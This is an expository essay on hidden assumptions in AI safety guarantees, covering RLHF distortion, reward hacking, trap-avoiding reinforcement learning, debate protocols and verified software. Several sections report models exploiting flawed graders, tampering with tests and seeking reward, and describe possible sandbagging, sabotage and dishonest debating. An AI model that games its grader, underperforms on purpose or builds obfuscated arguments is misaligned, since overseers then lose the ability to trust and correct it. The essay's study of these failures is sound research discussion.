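Disagreement between users can make a reward model favour the answer with the lower average value, even if each user follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Suppose 60 per cent of users value answer A at 0.3 and answer B at 0, while the others value A at 0 and B at 1. Let the log-odds of a user choosing A over B be ten times the difference between A's value and B's value to that user. A wins about 57 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher, but B's average value is 0.4 and A's is only 0.18. More comparisons would reduce the uncertainty in this ranking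 without correcting it.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this can get using distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method achieves. Some distortion is unavoidable if each user provides only one comparison. The distortion of RLHF with a KL limit can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices reflect their values, and it can be unbounded if the two responses in each comparison are not sampled independently. An alternative that treats alignment as a game between two policies achieves the lowest possible distortion, whatever the KL limit.

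A fitted reward can even favour the wrong group of responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses in two groups. A statistic computed from people's true preferences favours one group, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the other group the higher average reward.

Gölz and colleagues say that RLHF in effect aligns a model with a "mythical" user. A developer who answers these counterexamples by using "human preferences" to mean the fitted preferences is monster-barring. The theorem remains true under that definition, but it may describe preferences that no person holds.

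### What trained models find

Recent experiments suggest that models reach the excluded cases, mostly through errors that depend on the response rather than through heavy tails. Many developers now use bounded rewards, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rule out catastrophic Goodhart but not reward hacking.

Lyu and colleagues experimented with AI graders that had known flaws. One grader accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63 per cent of problems. The untrained model gave such degenerate answers only 19 times in 174,760. After the researchers planted such answers, the model learned to exploit its grader in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in no runs on easy ones. Most honest attempts at a hard problem fail, so an accepted exploit stands out and training reinforces it more strongly.

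These runs had no KL penalty, and one could have helped. Always giving a certain kind of response requires a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the base policy, where p is the probability of that kind of response under the base policy. At a base rate of 19 in 174,760, always exploiting the grader would require about 9.1 nats. The base policy solved the hard problems 16.6 per cent of the time, so always answering correctly would require about 1.8 nats. A KL limit between these two values would let the policy always answer correctly but prevent it from always exploiting the grader. The gap is smaller if the base policy exploits the grader more often. At a base rate of 4 per cent, always exploiting it would require only 3.2 nats.

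Some models may acquire such habits before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models number puzzles that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the test. Reinforcement learning amplified a tendency to cheat that models had learned from earlier training on examples, and the cheating carried over to other coding tasks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to infer general rules from examples. Some passed the automatic check without tampering with anything, but their answers avoided the intended reasoning.

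It is harder to tell whether a model is aiming at the reward itself, because trying to score well often produces the same behavior as trying to help. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates the two by training a model on synthetic documents to believe that its grader favors one thing and its users or developers want another. After this treatment, later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, without safety training, sided more with the grader than earlier versions did. Assuming that error and value are independent is particularly unsafe for such a model, because it would look for responses on which the grader is wrong.

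## Agents that learn by trial and the mistakes they cannot undo

An agent's action can change the situation it faces afterwards, sometimes permanently, whereas a chatbot's bad answer to one prompt usually doesn't affect the next. Most guarantees for agents that learn by acting assume that every such change can be reversed.

The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of:

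- a set of states
- a set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- a reward between 0 and 1 for each state

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent doesn't know the probabilities at first and has to learn them while its rewards already count. Its regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = (expected total reward of the reference policy) − (expected total reward of the agent)

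where both start in the same state and the reference policy is usually the best possible one. Regret is sublinear if Regret(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. A regret of 10√T, for example, is 0.1 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.01 per step after a million. If regret is linear, the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per step on average, however long it learns.

### Two environments that defeat every algorithm

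*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a small example to show that sublinear regret is impossible without further assumptions. The agent starts in state s₁, where it receives a reward of 1 per step. In state s₂ it receives a reward of 0 and has no way to leave. This makes s₂ a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost.

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
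| Environment 1 | Stay in s₁ | Go to s₂ for ever |
| Environment 2 | Go to s₂ for ever | Stay in s₁ |

The proof needs only the first step:

1. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the environments, so it chooses a with the same probability p in both.
2. In environment 1, it chooses b with probability 1 − p and loses the reward of the remaining T − 1 steps. Its regret is at least (1 − p)(T − 1).
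3. In environment 2, by the same reasoning, its regret is at least p(T − 1).
4. These add up to T − 1, so the regret in at least one environment is (T − 1)/2 or more, which is linear.

More computing power doesn't help, because the agent learns which environment it is in by taking a single action, and that action may already have put it in the trap. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a similar pair of environments and calls it a big open question for learning theory what an agent should do when there may be traps.

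### How standard theorems leave traps out

Many theorems assume that the agent can get from every state to every other. A mistake then loses only the reward the agent misses while recovering. If s₂ let the agent return to s₁ with probability 1/100 at each step, the wrong action would lose about 100 steps' reward. The agent would make that mistake once, and its regret would stay near 100 whether T was a thousand or a billion. Such bounds usually contain a term for how much reward a recoverable mistake can lose, and they become useless as that loss grows. This is lemma-incorporation, because the condition comes from the proof, which relies on the agent being able to recover from its experiments.

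Other theorems assume that someone resets the agent to its starting state after each episode. With episodes of 100 steps, the wrong choice loses 99 units of reward once. The assumption is realistic for board games and for training in a simulator. Kosoy gives spaceship control, surgery and rescue work as examples where it fails if no simulator models the physical world well enough for training.

A less obvious method is to measure regret by comparing the agent's reward with what the reference policy would earn in the states the agent visited. Suppose the agent chooses b in environment 1 and runs for a million steps. Its ordinary regret is 999,999, but its regret under the new definition is zero because no policy earns anything in s₂. Plaut and colleagues point out that this definition therefore counts an agent stuck in Hell as a success.

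That definition of regret suits a weather forecaster, whose predictions don't affect tomorrow's weather. Applying it to an agent whose actions have lasting effects is monster-barring, because the theorem still guarantees low regret, but regret no longer includes the worst thing the agent can do.

Kosoy observes that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Suppose an agent in environment 1 picks a random action 1 per cent of the time. It then takes b with probability 0.5 per cent at each step, and its chance of still being in s₁ after 1,000 steps is about 0.7 per cent. Reducing exploration over time may not prevent this. If the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, its chance of having avoided the trap after a million steps is about 0.06 per cent and keeps shrinking towards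 zero. Exploration could fade fast enough to leave a real chance of avoiding the trap, but the agent might then never try an action that would have been better.

Excluding traps from a safety guarantee is riskier than excluding rare storms from a bridge design, because an exploring agent tries every action available to it, including fatal ones.

### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy argues that avoiding traps requires prior knowledge, and that people often have this knowledge but can't easily write it down. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can therefore let an adviser choose an action, and it watches what happens. The adviser must satisfy two conditions in every state:

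- It never takes an action that loses long-term value, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε, where ε is some fixed positive number.

The agent begins with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It then works as follows:

1. Give every hypothesis the same probability.
2. At the start of each interval, pick a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and plan to follow the policy that would be optimal if it were true.
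3. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. If not, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities after each step, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff.

In the two-environment example, the hypotheses predict different actions by the adviser, so the agent delegates at once. It sees the adviser choose action a, concludes that it is in environment 1 and never needs help again.

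The number of delegations is limited because the agent starts with limited uncertainty and each delegation tends to reduce it. The agent delegates only when some hypothesis rules out the action it wants, so the adviser's choice tends to distinguish between the hypotheses. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gives an explicit limit on the average number of delegations. With ten hypotheses, a cutoff of 1 per cent and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 6,100, however long the agent runs, provided that it never discards the true hypothesis. The chance that it discards the true hypothesis is at most 9 per cent, averaged over the hypotheses. If it does, it may mistake a trap for a safe action.

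The 2019 theorem reduces this risk by lowering the cutoff as the agent plans further ahead. The agent discounts future rewards, counting a reward n steps away γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, so its planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. When the horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of delegations about tenfold. The agent can also outperform its adviser. For example, if every action is safe, an adviser who acts at random meets both conditions, but an agent that always delegated to that adviser would keep losing reward.

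However, the guarantee is loose. The bound on average regret grows roughly as N^1.5. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, then with 100 hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about 55 trillion steps. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the true environment is among the hypotheses.

The condition on the adviser is the hardest to accept. If the adviser enters a trap by mistake once in a million times, and every hypothesis allows for this, the agent will treat the trap as safe because it checks only whether the adviser might take the action. It will then enter the trap if that is the best action under the hypothesis it is following. In the 2017 version, Kosoy described a slightly weaker requirement, which lets the adviser be unreliable in some corrupted states as long as it never leads the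 agent into them, and called even this "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". Kosoy added that the requirement makes the model unsuitable for studying AI meant to prevent catastrophes, because the adviser must already be able to avoid them all.

### Did the theorem assume away traps after all?

Michael Cohen, a reader of the 2017 post, suspected a hidden condition and searched the post for the word "ergodic", which here means roughly that every state is reachable from every other. The word did not appear, but one proof included the assumption, "without loss of generality", that all states were reachable from the starting state. Cohen objected that discarding the unreachable states might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs.

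Nobody answered the comment there, but the objection seems mistaken. The line requires every state to be reachable from the start, not from every other state. In environment 1, the agent can reach s₂ from s₁ but can't return, so the example meets the condition and still contains a trap. Discarding states the agent could never reach changes nothing. Requiring the adviser to avoid traps would also be pointless if there were none. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2019), which announced the later version, likewise describes a bound that doesn't assume episodes or a trap-free environment.

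The closest thing to a reply came in the comments on *value learning is only asymptotically safe*, a post by Cohen. Kosoy explained the conditions on the adviser and conceded that going beyond finite MDPs or sufficiently ergodic environments "causes problems". One possible solution was to assume that, catastrophes aside, the adviser could always return to the best path through the states without taking too long. A commenter objected that returning is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately.

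Both may be right. A surgeon can never restore a patient to exactly the state before the first incision, but after most operations the important outcomes are still achievable. A useful condition would therefore require that the agent can recover lost value, even if it cannot return to the same state. Whether that holds depends on the job, and Kosoy's "most" leaves out the actions that a safety guarantee is meant to cover.

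### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

In a finite environment, an agent could eventually ask for help in each state. Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so an agent also needs to judge when a new situation is familiar enough to handle alone.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) begins with an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The total added risk has to shrink to zero, because a small average risk isn't enough. If the chance of catastrophe is 1/√T at each step, the average risk and the chance of surviving all T steps both shrink to zero as T grows. For T = 10,000, the risk is 1 per cent per step and the chance of survival is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

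The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and the theorem assumes that advice transfers between similar states. Let μ(s, x) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent is in state s and takes the action that the mentor would take in state x. The condition, called local generalisation, is

|μ(s, s) − μ(s, s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

for some fixed L. This alone isn't sufficient. In the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known set that is simple enough to learn.

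In the 2025 work, which they revised in 2026, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that also have to earn reward. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. Predict what the mentor would do. The agent improves these predictions by questioning the mentor at random moments.
2. Find the closest earlier state in which the agent asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar, and the mentor took the predicted action.
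3. If there is no such state within a distance r, ask the mentor and copy the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the predicted action.

Each wrong prediction adds at most Lr to the risk, because the mentor took the same action in a state no further than r away, and correct predictions add none. The total added risk is therefore at most Lr times the number of wrong predictions. If each state is a list of n numbers, Plaut and colleagues set r = T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of wrong predictions then grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)), so the total added risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

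Earning reward requires no change to the algorithm. The agent never observes rewards or risks, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the bound holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. One such definition is drifting into worse states than the mentor would have reached. A drift can cost at most one unit of reward per step, so the agent's regret relative to the mentor is at most about T times the bound on added risk. Regret and the number of queries both grow roughly as

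T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

which is sublinear, though only just when n is large. The table ignores constant factors.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a query, after a trillion steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 1% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 28% | 10²² |
| 100 | 87% | 10²⁰² |

The slow rate comes from having to cover an n-dimensional space with examples, and even a small CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Traps don't seem to be responsible, since Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for environments where every mistake is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably.

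The theorem replaces Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses with other conditions:

- The set of possible mentor policies has finite VC dimension, and the next state is never too predictable. Alternatively, the set has finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of prediction mistakes even if an adversary picks the states.
- Advice transfers between similar states.
- The agent measures the distance between states perfectly.
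- The agent observes the whole state.

The mentor doesn't have to avoid traps, but the agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor drives off a cliff, an agent that follows has no regret. Kosoy's stricter condition on the adviser allows a stronger guarantee, which compares the agent with the best possible policy.

Whether advice about one state applies to another depends on how the states are described. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on X-rays, where a 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, local generalisation could fail. They reply that the two spots would not be similar under a better description. This reply could become monster-barring, since we could dismiss any failure by saying that the states weren't really similar. The requirement that the agent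 measure distance under the better description prevents this. The agent doesn't need the description itself, but it does need a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that building one is a major open problem. An attacker who could make a strange state look familiar would stop the agent from asking for help when it needed to.

### The low-stakes setting

Researchers can also explicitly exclude irreversible mistakes and work on the remaining cases. In the essay *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only average behaviour over long periods matters, and developers can retrain the system before its mistakes add up to anything irreversible. This assumption excludes AI systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

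The formal version uses two numbers. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can matter, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. The other, k, is the delay in steps between collecting data and using a model trained on it. The goal is for the total value over T decisions to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than a constant times

ρk√T

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, each worth at most 1 dollar, and that k is 100 and the constant is 1. The shortfall is then at most 100,000 dollars, or 10 cents per decision. If a single decision could do a billion dollars of damage, the bound would be 100 trillion dollars.

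Christiano restricts the argument to low-stakes settings to separate two problems. When stakes are low, a change in the inputs does little harm because the system adapts after retraining, so the main remaining difficulty is finding a good objective to train on. The argument still isn't a complete proof for neural networks. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, has a √T regret bound only when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), and a neural network's loss isn't. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold in practice.

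Christiano divides alignment into the low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes, and says that nobody yet knows quite how to formulate the second. In Lakatos's terms, this is unusually candid exception-barring. The essay also argues that the low-stakes part is not trivial, because even in a world where every big change took thousands of small steps, AI could do enormous harm if people couldn't understand the steps.

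People can easily omit the exclusion when they quote the result. One commenter on the essay later declared victory on low-stakes alignment and concluded that the problem of finding a good objective was mostly solved, "given Paul's definition". Without that qualifier, the claim would seem to cover systems whose mistakes nobody can reverse. Developers also partly control whether a system meets the low-stakes condition, because the stakes of a decision depend on what the system has permission to do. A spam filter that only moves messages to a folder probably meets the condition, but it might not if it could delete messages permanently.

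## Debate between AI systems and the arguments it must leave out

Even when stakes are low, retraining can correct a system's mistakes only if someone notices them, and people may be unable to check the work of a system more capable than they are. In AI debate, a second system looks for flaws in the first one's answer. The two argue until their disagreement narrows to a claim small enough for a person to settle, and the developers reward the winner.

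*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a long piece of code. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The dispute moves to a single step of that function, then to a software library that the step uses, and finally to which version of the library is in use. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

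### The 2018 theorem

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved that debate can in principle settle very hard questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) restates their theorem, which is that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. The number of steps such a judge takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

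A simplified debate shows how this is possible. Suppose one debater claims that a program prints "yes" after 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion.

1. The debater states what the computer's memory contains halfway through.
2. The opponent says which half of the computation contains a mistake.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half.

After 40 rounds, only one step remains, and the judge checks it. If the original claim is false, at least one half is wrong in every round, so an honest opponent who always picks a wrong half will win. But the opponent may have to run the program to know which half is wrong. For a program with 2³⁰⁰ steps, the debate would last only 300 rounds, but no real computer could run the program to find the wrong halves.

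### Flaws that neither side can find

The theorem explicitly assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, which nobody expected of real debaters. According to Barnes and Christiano in *Debate update*, the hope was that capable models would represent problems in clever ways that let them find flaws anyway. Their 2020 experiments, with people as debaters and judges, undermined this hope. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

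For example, a dishonest debater can claim that the product of two huge primes is itself prime, split the possible values of its smaller factor into two ranges, and claim that neither range contains a factor. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that one of the claims about the ranges is false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one could quickly find the factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, and RSA encryption relies on factoring such numbers being impractical.

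Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might find this argument suspicious, but they could apparently construct less obvious ones for all the physics questions they had been studying. Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random will find the flaw only 1 per cent of the time. Otherwise the judge sees ten correct steps, just as in an honest argument. They conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong.

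This refutes an unstated assumption made when applying the 2018 theorem to real systems, that a capable honest debater can find a flaw whenever there is one. It does not refute the theorem itself.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) gave protocols in which the honest side no longer needs unlimited computing power. It needs only polynomial time, and it wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. They also proved one of their main theorems in Lean.

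In a debate about a legal contract, for example, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, one AI system writes out its reasoning in full, its opponent points to a faulty step, and a person reads only a few sentences. The honest system can find the fault because every step is written in a form that a person could check. The guarantee makes this written reasoning a condition, which is an example of lemma-incorporation. Researchers call this requirement a key limitation. It excludes arguments too long to write down and answers that a model has reached by recognising patterns and can't justify step by step.

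### A round of prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol goes back to breaking claims into parts but gives the opponent an easier job. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find a flaw and only says how likely each part is to be true. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a round as follows:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims.
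2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on whether earlier subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim in the next round.

In each round, the judge checks whether the new probabilities are consistent with the probability the estimator previously gave the current claim. If they are inconsistent in the direction the prover predicted, the prover wins points from the estimator; otherwise, it loses points to the estimator. The points at stake grow each round, so catching the estimator once, late in the debate, outweighs all the prover's earlier losses. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

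Suppose a false answer depends on 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 99 per cent probability of being true. The prover will almost certainly pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is only one percentage point too low, so the prover no longer gains much from obfuscation.

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. If an answer depends on 100 true subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99 per cent and treats them as independent, its probability that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. That is far too low, but the estimate for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point, so the prover has no large error to point to. The protocol therefore has to leave out correct arguments of this kind.

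### Which condition protects what

The theorem uses three properties, where n is the length of the question in bits:

- **Stability:** if the probability of every subclaim changes by less than ε, the probability of the main claim changes by less than ρε. Here ρ is below 1, and the main theorem sets it to ½.
- **Completeness:** if the prover has a stable way to break the question down and knows the right answer to every subclaim, it can earn an expected reward of at least (1 − ε)/n by being honest, whatever the estimator does.
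- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average reward to little more than 1/n times the share of questions it answers correctly.

In the example with 100 true subclaims, changing the probability of each by one percentage point changes the answer's probability by 63 points, whereas stability would allow a change of only half a point.

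Soundness doesn't require stability. If a correct answer has only unstable arguments, the prover may be unable to earn its reward and the question goes unanswered, but the prover still gains nothing by giving a false answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety, which other conditions protect.

| Condition | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
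| The argument is stable | A true answer loses |
| The prover knows the answers to its own subclaims | A true answer loses |
| The estimator knows what the prover knows | A false answer wins |
| Evidence is independent, if voting provides the stability | A false answer wins |
| The human judgement in the last round is right | A false answer wins |

The guarantee doesn't apply if the prover is a much stronger model than the estimator, because the two are supposed to have similar knowledge and computing power. Irving made this condition explicit only when a reader asked what happens if the prover can see a flaw that the estimator can't. The mathematical definition of the strategies each side can use includes the condition, but Irving acknowledged that the researchers had taken it for granted for years and may not have stated it.

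Soundness holds only on average over questions, so the prover can still win with a false answer to some of them. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it.

The phrase "comparable computing power" also understates how large the estimator may need to be. The bound on its size contains a factor of 2²ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor doesn't grow with the length of the question, but it can be enormous. With ε = 0.1 and a full argument of about n² steps, q is about 12,800 if the theorem's unspecified constants are 1, and the factor has more than 7,000 digits. A real estimator might be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that.

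### Voting with independent and correlated evidence

One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Suppose 11 pieces of evidence all support a true claim, and the estimator assigns each a probability of 95 per cent. The claim's probability would fall to about 57 per cent if it needed all 11, but stays above 99.999 per cent with a majority vote.

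This makes the result of the vote stable, but not necessarily correct. The table shows how often the majority is wrong if each piece of evidence points the wrong way 10 per cent of the time.

| Pieces of evidence | Independent | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 10% |

Eleven studies that all use the same faulty dataset are fully correlated, so they are either all right or all wrong. The vote is always unanimous and the argument looks as stable as possible, but one time in ten, the prover can win by defending a false conclusion. Partial correlation also limits voting. If a shared source misleads every study 2 per cent of the time, adding more studies never reduces the error below 2 per cent.

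Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) state that the protocol doesn't check whether pieces of evidence are independent. Asking the judge more questions of the same kind can't establish this either, because someone has to know where the evidence came from. The prover chooses the evidence, so training could favour provers that present copies of one source as separate confirmations.

### How far the result should change minds

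Beth Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but said it shouldn't substantially change views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. Barnes also found the paper's title, which refers to "avoiding obfuscation", "a bit misleading". Irving agreed and said the team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets to test for the problem.

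Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's, asked why the result shouldn't change minds, since it shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes replied that completeness had always been the problem, because the original challenge was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can be sound simply by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated. Barnes also pointed out that stability rules out any proof in which every step has to be correct.

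Barnes seems right about the original challenge, because the protocol doesn't accept the long, fragile honest arguments that prompted it. But the new theorem shows that an honest opponent no longer needs to find the flaw in an argument, which could be impossible in the older recursive debates.

### Protocols from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol whose rules make the exclusion explicit. The first debater breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors and wins immediately, or picks a subclaim at random to examine further.

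Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it. If the first debater says two-thirds do, but the claim is false, the debater must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper picked at random from the supposed supporters will be one of these at least a quarter of the time. If the first debater says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, the second debater can object that one error would change the result. With a one-in-four chance at each of five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, so about 4,700 debates would catch it with 99 per cent probability. A full search with 99 subclaims at each level would involve about 9.5 billion final claims.

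This guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. The second debater can also use the same strategy against every opponent, whereas in the 2025 theorem the estimator's strategy may depend on the prover's.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can obtain judgements but can't examine how people reach them. Their count of judgements includes the judge's decisions and the second debater's predictions of them. A better proof alone would therefore not be enough to accept fragile arguments efficiently. A protocol would have to give up the black-box assumption, and the researchers leave open how to do that.

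In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that the debaters are equally able and that one is truthful. They remove the second debater but keep a condition much like stability. When a conclusion can be wrong only if more than 1 per cent of the judgements behind it are wrong, about 460 random checks of a wrong conclusion's judgements will find an error with 99 per cent probability. Their protocols must also ensure that the system reports the right judgements for checking. They offer an alternative for judgements with a simple algebraic structure, but there is little reason to expect human judgements to have that structure.

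### The safety-case sketch

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how much else a developer would need besides the theorem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four main claims:

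1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

A proof of the debate theorem would mainly support the claim that good play leads to correct answers. It would show that debate gives nearly the same results as an impossibly long process in which people judged every branch of every argument. It would also support part of the claim about training, by showing that good players with limited computing power exist.

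The other assumptions need separate evidence. A model might deliberately avoid trying a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that very little earlier work analyses learning in debates. The sketch also assumes low stakes, which the company would try to achieve by running the agent in an offline data centre that it regularly resets. Boxes are left blank where premises still lack support, including the box for evidence of stability. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can currently make a strong case this way.

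They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure. Random errors should average out during training, but shared biases won't. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving conceded that systematic bias could lead to wrong answers even if every branch were judged.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks sway people judging AI debates. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story and chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a trick: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early framing of the evidence. The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect of each trick on its own was too uncertain to establish.

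The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever sways judges. The participants read whole debates, whereas in the protocols above a person settles one narrow claim, which may leave less room for rhetoric, though the experiment didn't test this.

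## Verified software and the world its specification assumes

Rhetoric cannot sway a proof checker as it can a person judging a debate. The value of a checked proof about software still depends on whether the specification describes the right behavior and whether the premises match the machine that runs the code.

### Code, specification and environment

Besides the code itself, a proof about a program needs a specification and a model of the environment, which describes what each instruction does and which inputs can arrive. A common notation is

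{P} code {Q}

which means that if P is true before the code runs, Q is true when it finishes. For example, many programs search a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, and each time they compute a midpoint:

{lo ≤ hi} mid := (lo + hi)/2, rounded down {lo ≤ mid ≤ hi}

If lo ≤ hi, then lo + hi lies between 2lo and 2hi, so (lo + hi)/2 lies between lo and hi. Rounding down can't take the result below lo, because lo is a whole number.

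This proof assumes that whole numbers can be any size, but many programs store them in 32 bits, which cannot hold anything above 2,147,483,647. If lo is 1 billion and hi is 2 billion, the sum typically wraps round to −1,294,967,296, and the midpoint is −647,483,648. A proof that modelled the machine's arithmetic would fail at the addition. The programmer could then add the condition that lo + hi fits in 32 bits (lemma-incorporation), or rewrite the code as lo + (hi − lo)/2, which is safe whenever lo is not negative.

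The specification can also be flawed. If it only requires a sorting program to produce a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

A guarantee's trusted base is everything it relies on that nobody has proved. This usually includes the hardware, the compiler (which translates source code into machine instructions) and the proof checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers the checker a minor worry, because it is a small program that is itself verified and will reject an invalid proof even if a language model wrote it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is more cautious and lists the checker, the definitions and the models as parts that people still have to examine. Because a proof makes a claim about every input, one mistake in any of these parts can undermine it.

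### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which program may use which part of memory. In 2009 its developers published a proof that its source code does exactly what a formal specification requires. Later proofs extend to the machine instructions and to security properties, though not on every processor. According to the seL4 project, the proofs also imply that the kernel has no buffer overflows, memory leaks or several other common programming errors. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and attackers often exploit such errors to take control.

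The seL4 developers publish a list of the assumptions behind the proofs. For each assumption, the table adds an example of what could go wrong if it failed.

| Assumption | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The handwritten assembly code is correct | The kernel gives one program another's data |
| The boot code sets up the machine correctly | The kernel starts in a state the proof never considers |
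| The kernel manages caches and address tables correctly | A program reads memory it should not |
| The hardware behaves as its manual describes | Correct instructions give wrong results |
| No device misuses direct memory access (DMA) | A network card overwrites the kernel |

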